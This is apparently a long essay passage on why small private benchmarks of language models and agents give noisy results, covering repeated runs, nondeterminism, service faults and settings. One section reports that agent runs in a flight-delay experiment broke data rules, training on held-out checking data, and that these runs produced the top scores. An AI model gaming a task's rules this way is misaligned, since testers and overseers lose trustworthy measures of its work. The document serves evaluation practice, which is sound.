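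A ranking can also be reliable at one end only. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they analysed the structure of a small set of prompts. When he resampled the prompts, the two worst models kept their places in 99 and 86 per cent of the samples. The top two kept theirs in 68 per cent each, and the middle four in only 27 to 48 per cent. More runs don't always separate models that rank close together. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each and still couldn't separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

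### Why the top score is probably too high

Even if every score in a private ranking is unbiased, the highest is likely to be an overestimate, because picking the top score favours lucky runs, as keeping the best of several attempts does. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose ten models each have a true average of 60 per cent on the same 20 prompts, with the run-to-run standard error of 7 points from the earlier example. If each model is run once, the highest of the ten scores will be about 71 per cent on average. If the tester runs the top-scoring model again, its expected score is 60 per cent.

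This makes a record score a bad target for the next model. An eleventh model that is as good as the others would set a new record only about one time in eleven, and a model that is truly 10 points better would appear to tie the record. A tester who always compares new models with the record could easily conclude that progress has stopped. It's better to decide before the run which model to compare with, such as the new model's predecessor, or to run the record holder again and use only its new score.

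Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They adjusted the average excess for the smaller sample size and subtracted it from the leader's published score. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark and scored them again on the other half. The winners' scores on the first half were an average of 2.38 points higher than on the second before the correction, and differed by 0.73 points after it.

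The corrections for the 14 leaders ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest, 3.86 and 3.07, were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks, which is more than many private sets have. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the top score fell from 79.2 to 78.3 per cent, a correction larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record during 2025. Xu and colleagues point out that keeping the prompts secret doesn't reduce the effect, because it comes from ordinary sampling noise. Halving the effect takes about four times as many tasks.

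Testing every pair of models in a ranking raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs at the 5 per cent level. At least one pair differed significantly 19 per cent of the time. When he compared six real models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before he corrected for the number of comparisons, and 3 did afterwards.

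The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. With 15 pairs, the threshold becomes 0.33 per cent, and a model that loses no prompts must win at least ten to reach it in a sign test. Few sets of 20 prompts will produce that result. A tester who chooses one comparison in advance can keep the 5 per cent threshold.

### Running the same model twice

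A tester can find out how much of a gap between two models might be noise by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He was studying whether fine-tuning changes how models behave on questions about matters such as accepting human oversight, and he had every version of every model answer every question twice. Both sets of answers came from the same model, so any difference between them was noise.

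On questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Across 40 versions, the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero twice, the number expected by chance. If it had excluded zero ten times, Kaplan would have known that his intervals were too narrow.

The totals from a single pair of runs on 20 prompts may agree by luck, so the number of prompts whose result changed is more informative. Each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so if c prompts change, the totals typically differ by about √c. In the earlier example, about four of the 20 prompts would change, so the totals would typically differ by two prompts, or 10 points. Two different models that are equally good on every prompt would differ by about as much, so a lead of one or two prompts is weak evidence that one model is better.

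The noise depends on the model. Kaplan calculates the smallest difference that a test would detect 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On the self-interest questions, this was about 3 points for a reasoning model that gave the desired answer about 95 per cent of the time, and 8 to 11 points for a model that gave it about 63 per cent of the time. A null test on a model that passes nearly everything would therefore understate the prompt set's noise. It is better to run the test on a model that scores close to the ones being compared. Under Wang's rule, 2.8 standard errors is about 31 points for 20 prompts and 14 points for 100, so small private sets will miss many real improvements.

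*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, supports a similar conclusion with repeated runs on a somewhat larger set. Its developers ran ten models five times each, and the average score on the 28 main tasks had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs. About 82 per cent of model-task pairs had the same outcome in all five runs. The developers judged this steady enough to support their main finding, that how models give commands to the software has a large effect, but not to support "fine rankings between deployments separated by only one or two passes".

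A null test doesn't measure prompt-sampling variation, so another 20 prompts might still reverse a lead that looks steady.

### Repeating only the near ties

Most comparisons don't need a second run, because the gap is either large or unimportant. A second run helps with the rest, but the tester has to decide when to repeat before seeing the scores. If they rerun a comparison only when their favourite model loses, and keep the second result, a favourite that is no better than its rival will win 75 per cent of the time, ignoring ties.

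A workable rule for 20 prompts might be:

1. If the two models differ by at most three prompts, run both of them four more times.
2. Average each model's results over all five runs, including the first, and rank the models by those averages.
3. Stop there, whatever the result.

The rule treats both models alike. The third step is needed because a tester who continues until one model is three prompts ahead will eventually find a winner, even between two copies of the same model.

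With a run-to-run standard error of 7 points for each model, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 10 points. Averaging five runs of each model reduces this to 4.5 points. If one model is truly 5 points better on these prompts, its chance of ranking first rises from about 69 per cent with one run each to 87 per cent with five, counting each tie as half a win. The tester can adjust the number of runs after a null test. *Do Repetitions Matter?* led to similar advice in a post by the same team, *Our experience running independent evaluations on LLMs*, which recommends a small pilot to see how much the results vary before choosing the number of repetitions.

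As with standard errors, repeats don't count as independent results in a significance test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses the extreme case of temperature zero to show why. If all five runs were identical, the 5–1 split would become 25–5, and a sign test that counted every run separately would give a p-value of 0.0003 instead of 0.22, even though the repeats added no information. The tester should first average each model's results on each prompt, then compare the 20 pairs of averages. The library that Chandrahas describes includes a suitable test, which randomly flips the signs of the 20 differences to estimate how often chance alone would produce a lead as large as the real one.

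It's best to do the repeats soon after the first run, while both models are still available. Four of the eight model services Sarkar used were withdrawn within ten weeks of his measurements. If one model is gone, rerunning the other makes only that model's average more precise. The missing model's single score stays as noisy as before, so the tester should treat a close result as a tie.

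## Why identical runs of an agent give different results

Most of the tests so far require a single answer. An agent is a model that a harness calls repeatedly. On each call, the model reads everything so far and picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text. Two runs that start from the same prompt stop being the same test as soon as one action differs, because the model works from different information from then on. This happens, for example, if one run opens the right file and the other opens a different one.

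*Same Agent, Different Score* describes five games of Zork, an old text adventure, that the small model Gemma 4 26B played under identical settings. The temperature was only 0.2, and each game had a limit of 100 turns. The scores were 25, 25, 0, 40 and 5, so no single game matched the average of 19. Zork calculates the score automatically, so no human grader added to the variation. In the best game the model reached 40 points in 48 turns, and in another it never entered the house.

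### Many steps that each usually work

Suppose a task takes 30 steps, the model gets each one right with probability 0.98, and any error ruins the task. The success probability is then

$$p = 0.98^{30} \approx 0.55.$$

A model that almost never makes a mistake on one step can have close to an even chance of completing the whole task. With the same error rate, every task from 15 to 68 steps long has a success probability p between 25 and 75 per cent. A single attempt is least informative about p in that range.

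Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. An agent can notice a failed test and fix its mistake. If it recovers from half of its errors, the effective success rate per step rises to 99 per cent and p rises to 74 per cent. An uncorrected mistake can also make later mistakes more likely.

The same arithmetic magnifies small differences in ability, which helps when comparing models. Two models that get 99 and 98 per cent of steps right are nearly impossible to tell apart on single steps, but their success rates on 30-step tasks are 74 and 55 per cent. So although long tasks give noisier results, a modest set of them can still separate two models that would appear tied on a quiz.

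### Why temperature zero doesn't make runs identical

The same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

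A language model's answer to the same request can depend on how many other people are using the service. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab shows that the usual programs for running language models give identical results when they process an identical batch. This mostly rules out a common explanation, that the many processors in a graphics chip may finish their shares of a sum in a different order each time.

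The rounding errors are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.8 per cent and "have" 43.9 per cent in one run, while in another "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. After that token, the two answers continued from different text.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of that software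 took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations, about the same as the percentage of heads in repeated sets of 30 coin tosses. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit removed nearly all the variation, but it is slower and uses more memory, so few commercial services would want to use it.

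Even with the batch problem fixed, the software from Thinking Machines Lab still gives different results on different types of chip, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out. The paper proposes a version that doesn't. A tester using a hosted model can't control the batching, the software or the chip. Even a perfectly repeatable run would show only one of the many courses the agent might take, since a slightly different wording of the prompt could lead to another.

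### Ten runs through 500 coding tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest set of repeated measurements in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models, each with two harnesses and at two temperatures, one of them zero. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

Within one combination, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored from 28.8 to 32.4 per cent with the simpler harness at temperature 1. These ranges would widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Two single runs of equally good agents would therefore typically differ by about 2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that many published improvements are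 no larger than that.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature in four of the six comparisons and the same in the other two. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so temperature zero may not increase the variation. For DeepSWE-preview, temperature zero also changed what was being measured, since the average score fell from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent with one harness and from 34.4 to 19.2 per cent with the other. Devstral 2 scored about the same at both temperatures.

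A spread of a few points on 500 tasks would be much larger on a small private benchmark. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies an average single-attempt variance (the w of earlier sections) of about 0.11, compared with 0.055 for GPT-4.1 on the LeetCode problems. On 20 tasks with an average variance of 0.11, the standard deviation between runs would be 7.5 points, and the best and worst of ten runs would typically be more than 20 points apart.

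Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs of each agent a tester needs to detect an improvement 80 per cent of the time, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With σ for the standard deviation between runs and Δ for the true gain, the number is

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The table gives their results for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed. The second column gives the equivalent gain for a set of 20 similar tasks, where run-to-run variation is five times as large.

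| True gain on 500 tasks | Same difficulty of detection on 20 tasks | Runs each, σ = 0.7 | Runs each, σ = 1.5 | Runs each, σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 points | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 10 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 25 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Confirming a one-point gain with 36 runs of 500 tasks takes 18,000 attempts per agent, so hardly anyone will do it. Large gains can be confirmed with few runs. None of these numbers include variation from prompt sampling.

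### Which early differences matter

At temperature 1, two runs of DeepSWE-preview on the same task typically first differed at token position 5. At temperature zero, they typically first differed at position 56, which was still within the first 1 per cent of the whole record.

In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B had to make a class in Django, a framework for building websites, work with Python's ordinary loops. At temperature zero, both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run guessed the right file and searched only there, but it inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The second searched a whole directory, looked at more of the code and succeeded.

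The choice of "search" or "check" may not have decided the outcome. Runs at temperature 1 nearly always differ within a few tokens, including pairs that both succeed, so most early differences must be harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates differences in the order of tool calls from differences in their details, using 1,140 records of six models on 19 tasks. Agents mostly called the same tools in the same order and varied the details, such as the wording of a search. They succeeded more often when the order of tools was more consistent across runs, but variation in the details had no significant relation to success.

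Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a similar pattern in agents that answered questions by searching a small collection of documents. With Llama 3.1 70B, repeated runs took different actions by the second step on half of the questions. The model was right 72 per cent of the time on those questions and 86 per cent on the others. Part of the gap comes from difficulty, since a hard question can cause both different actions across runs and errors. For all four models, agreement between runs at the second step was a poor predictor of whether the final answer would be right.

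*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* also reports that a clearer task description did more for consistency than a better choice of model. A tester can therefore remove unintended ambiguities from the tasks before the first run. But if the tester's real requests are usually vague, spelling out every step would change what the benchmark tests.

### Fifty-two attempts at the same job

A benchmark with hundreds of tasks averages out much of the luck, but a test that gives each new agent one large job does not. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied such a test by repeating one job hundreds of times. The agent received a working program that predicts which American flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and had up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers then scored the finished program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score,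 called AUC, is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen late flight as riskier than a punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

One experiment combined three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Excluding runs that broke the rules, the average scores of the six pairings spanned a range of 0.0095. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so chance differences between runs affected the score more than the choice of pairing did. Very little of this variation came from measurement, since scoring a program on a million flights has an error of about 0.0005 and retraining the same program changed its score by about 0.0002. The rest came from what the agents did. For example, runs that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, even within a single pairing.

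When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two harnesses on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker harness had the higher average in 28 to 44 per cent of all possible draws. They estimate that reliably detecting the largest differences they saw between harnesses on two of the models would take between 39 and 113 runs of each harness.

A change of model was easier to detect, but one run of each model still wasn't enough. The researchers repeated the experiment with GLM-5.3, a larger version of one of the two models. Across about 150 runs of each version, the larger one scored 0.0091 higher on average. That is a difference of seven standard errors, which leaves little doubt that it was better on this job. With one run of each, the smaller model would still have scored higher 28 per cent of the time. This would have happened 15 per cent of the time with the pi harness and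 35 per cent with OpenCode, because the upgrade helped pi much more. The difference between harnesses may not be general, since the researchers noticed it only after seeing earlier results and it faded on other data.

A tester who gave the smaller model three attempts and the larger model one would have seen almost no improvement from the upgrade. The smaller model's median score was 0.7385 with one attempt and 0.7473 with the best of three, chosen on a separate set of flights. The larger model's median with one attempt was 0.7482.

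### The highest scores broke the rules

Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules on data. In five, the agent trained its program on labelled flights that it was supposed to use only for checking its progress. In the other five, each prediction depended partly on the other flights in the batch, which the rules also forbid. The seven highest scores came from these ten runs. Excluding them lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changes the gaps between the pairings' averages.

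Rule-breaking runs were only 3 per cent of the total, so they are a minor problem for someone who records every run but a serious one for someone who keeps the best result, since the highest score is then likely to come from a run that cheated, intentionally or not. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend rejecting rule-breaking runs before comparing any scores. The tester of a private benchmark should write down in advance what counts as a violation and read the records of ordinary runs as well as surprising ones, because checking only the high scores would push the average down.

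### When half the tasks are unstable

In the LeetCode study, a model's five runs all agreed on about 80 per cent of problems. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found much less agreement on a test of coding agents. The agent does each of the test's 16 jobs twice, once for a neutral simulated user and once for a rude one, which makes 32 test points. The researchers ran the same agent, based on the open-weight model GLM-5.1, through the test five times and counted how often its work passed automatic checks.

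| Passes out of five | Test points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Half of the points (16 of 32) gave mixed results, which is a larger share than Podivilov and colleagues suggest when they describe the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable points. However, they chose a mid-range model to expose variation, and a model that passed or failed nearly everything would have looked steadier.

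The overall score was still stable, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. It averages six measures, and five of those are ratings by another model, which varied less than the automatic checks. The pass rate, only one of the six, accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance in the overall score. The overall score can therefore stay steady even when the set of jobs that get done changes a lot between runs.

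The counts in the table are enough to estimate the two parts of the variance from earlier. The run-to-run part, w, comes to about 0.13, and the part due to differences between tasks, b, to about 0.07. Unlimited repetition could therefore narrow the interval for the score by about 40 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the typical model on LeetCode. (This treats the 32 points as independent, although they come in pairs that share a job.)

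That weakens the case for running each prompt only once. In the earlier costing, one run was best for a set shared across 20 models. With the AgentLens ratio of w to b, two runs would be slightly better. But agent attempts are often expensive, and a job that takes an hour and costs several dollars again favours running more tasks once each.

### Repeated attempts that are too much alike

The formulas so far treat repeated attempts at a task as independent tosses of the same biased coin. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Buran and Čadek tested a version of that assumption on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. They predicted each success probability from the agent's general ability and the task's difficulty, and found that the results varied more than coin tosses with those probabilities would.

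They got a much better fit by letting the true probability scatter around the predicted one. With k attempts at a task whose predicted probability is p, the variance of the number of passes is then

$$k\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr],$$

where ρ measures how alike the attempts are and the bracket is the design effect from earlier. Suppose the prediction is 0.6 and an agent makes ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the number of passes has a standard deviation of 1.5 around an average of six. If ρ is 0.25, it is 2.8, and one pass or ten passes would no longer be very surprising.

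The excess means that further attempts at the same task add less information than they seem to. It doesn't make a single attempt noisier, because the bracket equals 1 for one attempt. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover known security flaws, also reports that repeated passes are more alike than independent ones would be.

There are at least two possible causes. An agent may be better or worse at a particular task than its general ability suggests, so it repeatedly passes or fails that task. The remedy is more tasks. Or something may affect a whole run, such as a fault at the provider, in which case a tester should spread the runs over several days. Data from Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough check on the second cause. For DeepSWE-preview with the fuller harness, independent attempts would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs, and the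 observed figure was 1.5. Shared faults therefore probably added little variation in that combination.

When Buran and Čadek allowed for the extra variation, the ranking of agents barely changed but the uncertainty increased. They say the usual methods substantially understate this uncertainty.

### Other tasks and closed models

Much of this evidence comes from open-weight models, and the flight experiment covers only one job. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka expect similar patterns elsewhere, but not effects of the same size, and their follow-up supports that caution. When they scored the finished programs on flights from the next year, only a third of the improvement over the original program remained. The larger model's advantage shrank from 0.0091 to 0.0027. With a gap that small, the smaller model would win about 38 per cent of one-run comparisons. Variation within a pairing (0.0060) was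 still larger than the spread between pairings (0.0021).

Closed models vary too, though probably less. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions at temperature 0.7. Llama 3.1 70B, the only open-weight model, averaged 4.2 different sequences of actions per question, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.4 for GPT-5 and 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models ranked in the same order on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where he measured how much the number of steps varied. In a small test at temperature zero, Claude and Gemini repeated the same actions every time, but the tasks took only about five steps, and an agent can take the same actions while wording its reasoning differently.

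Single runs put Mehta's four models in the wrong order 29 per cent of the time. Most of the errors were presumably swaps between models with close scores, either Claude (81.5 per cent) and GPT-5 (79.6) or Llama (73.7) and Gemini (72.2).

Newer models won't necessarily remove this variation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. The component of their reliability score closest to run-to-run variation is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's chance of passing a task. This average equals 1 if the agent always passes or always fails each task, and 0 if it passes each task half the time. A better model raises the average on old tasks by passing them every time. But testers then tend to replace those tasks with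 longer ones, and a model that gets 99.8 per cent of steps right has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 steps without an error.

None of these studies covers every feature of the agents people use at work. Bjarnason and colleagues, for instance, used harnesses that keep the entire record of a run in the model's context. Many commercial harnesses summarise the record when it gets too long, so two runs with nearly identical histories could continue from different summaries. How much variation this adds is still unknown.

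## When the service or the settings differ between runs

Suppose a tester caps the length of answers, and a new model that reasons at length hits the cap on 5 of 20 prompts. Those five answers are cut off and fail. If the model would otherwise have solved three of them, its score drops from 60 per cent to 45. A second run the same afternoon would give about the same score, and so would a set of 200 similar prompts. More runs or prompts average out random variation in the model's answers, which raises some scores and lowers others, but the cap can only lower scores and does so in every run.

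Other conditions affect a whole run but may be different the next day, such as an overloaded server, a faulty version of the harness or a changed system prompt. Write τ for the standard deviation of the score that such conditions cause from one occasion to another. If a tester runs a fixed set of n prompts k times on each of m separate occasions, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{w}{mnk},$$

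where w is the average single-attempt variance, as before. More prompts and more same-day repeats shrink only the second term. Take τ = 5 points and w = 0.10 as an illustration. One run of 20 prompts then has a standard error of 8.7 points. Ten runs in one afternoon reduce it to 5.5, and 2,000 prompts run once reduce it to 5.0. Ten runs on ten different days reduce it to 2.7. Even that wouldn't help with the length cap, which is there every day until somebody notices it.

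### Three faults in the summer of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in how the company ran its models. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests when it began on 5 August, and 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August, after the company changed how it spread the load. The second corrupted the output of three models for several days, and the third affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, as InfoQ (2025) reported.

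Anthropic called the misrouting "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had handled a request, it would probably handle the follow-ups too. An agent's task can consist of dozens of follow-ups, so one misrouted request at the start could spoil the whole attempt. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

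### MarginLab's daily test of Claude Code

In response to that report, MarginLab, a company with no ties to the model developers, began testing Claude Code daily on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* explains that MarginLab runs Claude Code without adding its own harness, to measure the performance users get.

In late January 2026, the test's baseline was 58 per cent. Its latest daily score was 50 per cent, and its 30-day score was 54 per cent from 655 attempts. MarginLab labelled the 30-day drop statistically significant. Programmers argued about it on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces.

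The daily score proved nothing. If the true pass rate is 58 per cent and each task is an independent draw, 95 per cent of daily scores fall within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{50}} = 13.7 \text{ points}$$

of it. (MarginLab's own threshold was 14.0 points at the time and later 13.8.) A day would have to come in at 44 per cent or lower to count as a drop. An unchanged service would score 50 per cent or less about one day in six.

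For 655 attempts, the same formula gives a threshold of 3.8 points, so a 4-point drop is barely statistically significant. But the formula ignores error in the baseline, which is presumably an average of earlier runs. If the baseline also came from 655 attempts, the threshold rises to 5.3 points and the drop is no longer significant. To keep a 4-point drop significant, the baseline would need more than 5,000 attempts, or over 100 days of testing.

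The formula also treats every attempt as a new task, but MarginLab apparently used the same 50 tasks every day. Repeating the tasks makes the comparison paired, which leaves only run-to-run variation. The table uses w = 0.11, estimated earlier from ten runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified.

| Assumption | Threshold for 50 attempts | Threshold for 655 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks, baseline known exactly | 13.7 points | 3.8 points |
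| New tasks, baseline from equally many attempts | 19.3 | 5.3 |
| Same tasks, baseline known exactly | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Same tasks, baseline from equally many attempts | 13.0 | 3.6 |

The last row probably comes closest to what MarginLab did, and there the 30-day drop is significant again, though barely. That row still assumes that conditions were the same every day. The 655 attempts amount to about 13 days of testing, and if ordinary differences between days had a τ of just 3 points, the threshold would be 4.3. I consider the drop weak evidence that something had changed, and it doesn't indicate what changed.

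Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, suggested in the thread that MarginLab use 300 tasks and run them 5 or 10 times a day. With the same w, that would cut the run-to-run standard error of a daily score from 4.7 points to 0.9 or 0.6. He added that a lot of the variance could come from things like overloaded servers at Anthropic. Repeats would average out variance from server load only if they were spread over the day. A tester may not want to average it out, though, since someone who works at the busiest hours gets the overloaded service.

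Press mentioned that developers sometimes give free credits to people who run popular benchmarks. Another user replied that the developer would then know which requests to handle more carefully. This is less of a concern for someone who runs a private benchmark through an ordinary paid account.

Then a member of the Claude Code team wrote in the thread that a fault had entered the harness on 26 January and that the team had rolled it back on 28 January. The fault may well have lowered some scores, but it probably doesn't explain the 4-point drop in MarginLab's 30-day average. At most three daily runs, or 150 of the 655 attempts, fell in that window. To cause the drop on their own, those runs would have had to score about 17 points below the baseline, and the day that worried people was 8 points below.

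### Faults that a benchmark doesn't trigger

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new round of complaints to three changes in its products. None of the changes affected the API, so a tester who used the API would not have seen the problems.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April. Anyone who tested one model in February and another in March on default settings was comparing different amounts of reasoning as well as different models.

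The second change was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but a bug kept clearing it on every later turn. Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. A benchmark that runs its tasks without a break would never trigger this bug, however many tasks it has.

The third was a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. On a private set of 20 prompts, a drop of 3 percentage points is a little over half a prompt.

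A personal benchmark has too few questions to detect small losses in accuracy. *When LLMs get significantly worse* reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. An identical rerun changed the mark on 1.3 per cent of questions. Switching to another chip, other software or a single processor changed 2.4 to 2.8 per cent, with gains and losses roughly cancelling out. Storing part of the model's working memory in a coarser number format, which saves money, lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. That drop was clearly significant with 25,000 questions but would be undetectable with 20.

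Serious faults are easier to detect. When the researchers ran a compressed version of the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 18 per cent, against 57 for the original. Twenty prompts would usually be enough to notice a drop that large. A spot check of the same compressed model in different software showed a much smaller loss, which pointed to a bug in the first program.

Users often suspect providers of quietly serving a cheaper version of a model when demand is high. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. A small private benchmark can't settle the question unless the drop in quality is very large.

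### The same name for a different model

Sometimes the model itself changes. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders counted harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help, and weighted each instance by its strength.

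The SpiralBench benchmark was run on OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest in August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues tested the model again in early October with the same 14 opening messages. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. It found roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Human graders, who marked only the October conversations, found about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful.

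The model behind the name most likely changed in the two months between the tests. The two groups could easily have differed in some detail of the set-up, but ChatGPT-4o, which both also tested, scored about the same each time. A difference in procedure is therefore unlikely to explain such a large reversal. OpenAI's documentation describes the name as pointing to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using, so the model can change while the name stays the same. Where a provider offers a name with a date in it, a tester should use that one.

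The study also compared the API with the ChatGPT website. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was much smaller and in the opposite direction. The website can add its own instructions and filters, so a score from the API may not apply to the website, or the reverse.

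### Hosts, limits and reasoning levels

Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter examined the choices that affect benchmark scores. Its main example was GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Four public programs for running it word the instructions differently and use default temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the wording and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, but they varied about as much when it changed nothing.

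Changing the harness made a bigger difference, shifting GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 per cent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Even the format of a program's requests can matter. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point gap between two formats on a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

Epoch AI also ran several open-weight models through different hosting companies and found differences between hosts for every model. Some hosts refused requests because there were too many. Some returned empty answers, or cut answers off well below the limit they advertised. A service between Epoch AI and one host failed to pass on the requested reasoning level, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Someone who recorded only the requested level might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help.

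Hosts did noticeably worse with the recently released GLM-4.6 than with the older Qwen3, so a run on release day may underrate a new model. People who test that early could repeat the run a month later, provided they do it for every model and not just those that scored poorly. Using the developer's own service would avoid many of the faults, but Epoch AI warns that developers' services often protect data less well than other hosts, which matters if the prompts are secret.

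Reasoning levels can be hard to control even on a good host. Epoch AI notes on its page about Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that some agent programs set or adjust the level themselves, and the tester can neither see nor correct it. The level can also hide a change in a model. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour on his test questions shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, it didn't visibly shift until 90 per cent of the advice was harmful.

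For agents, the computer they work on is another setting. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the machine set-ups with the least and most resources. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits by running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the results. A private tester can do the same, and should at least avoid running one model on an idle laptop and the next on a busy one.

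### When the same words don't suit every model

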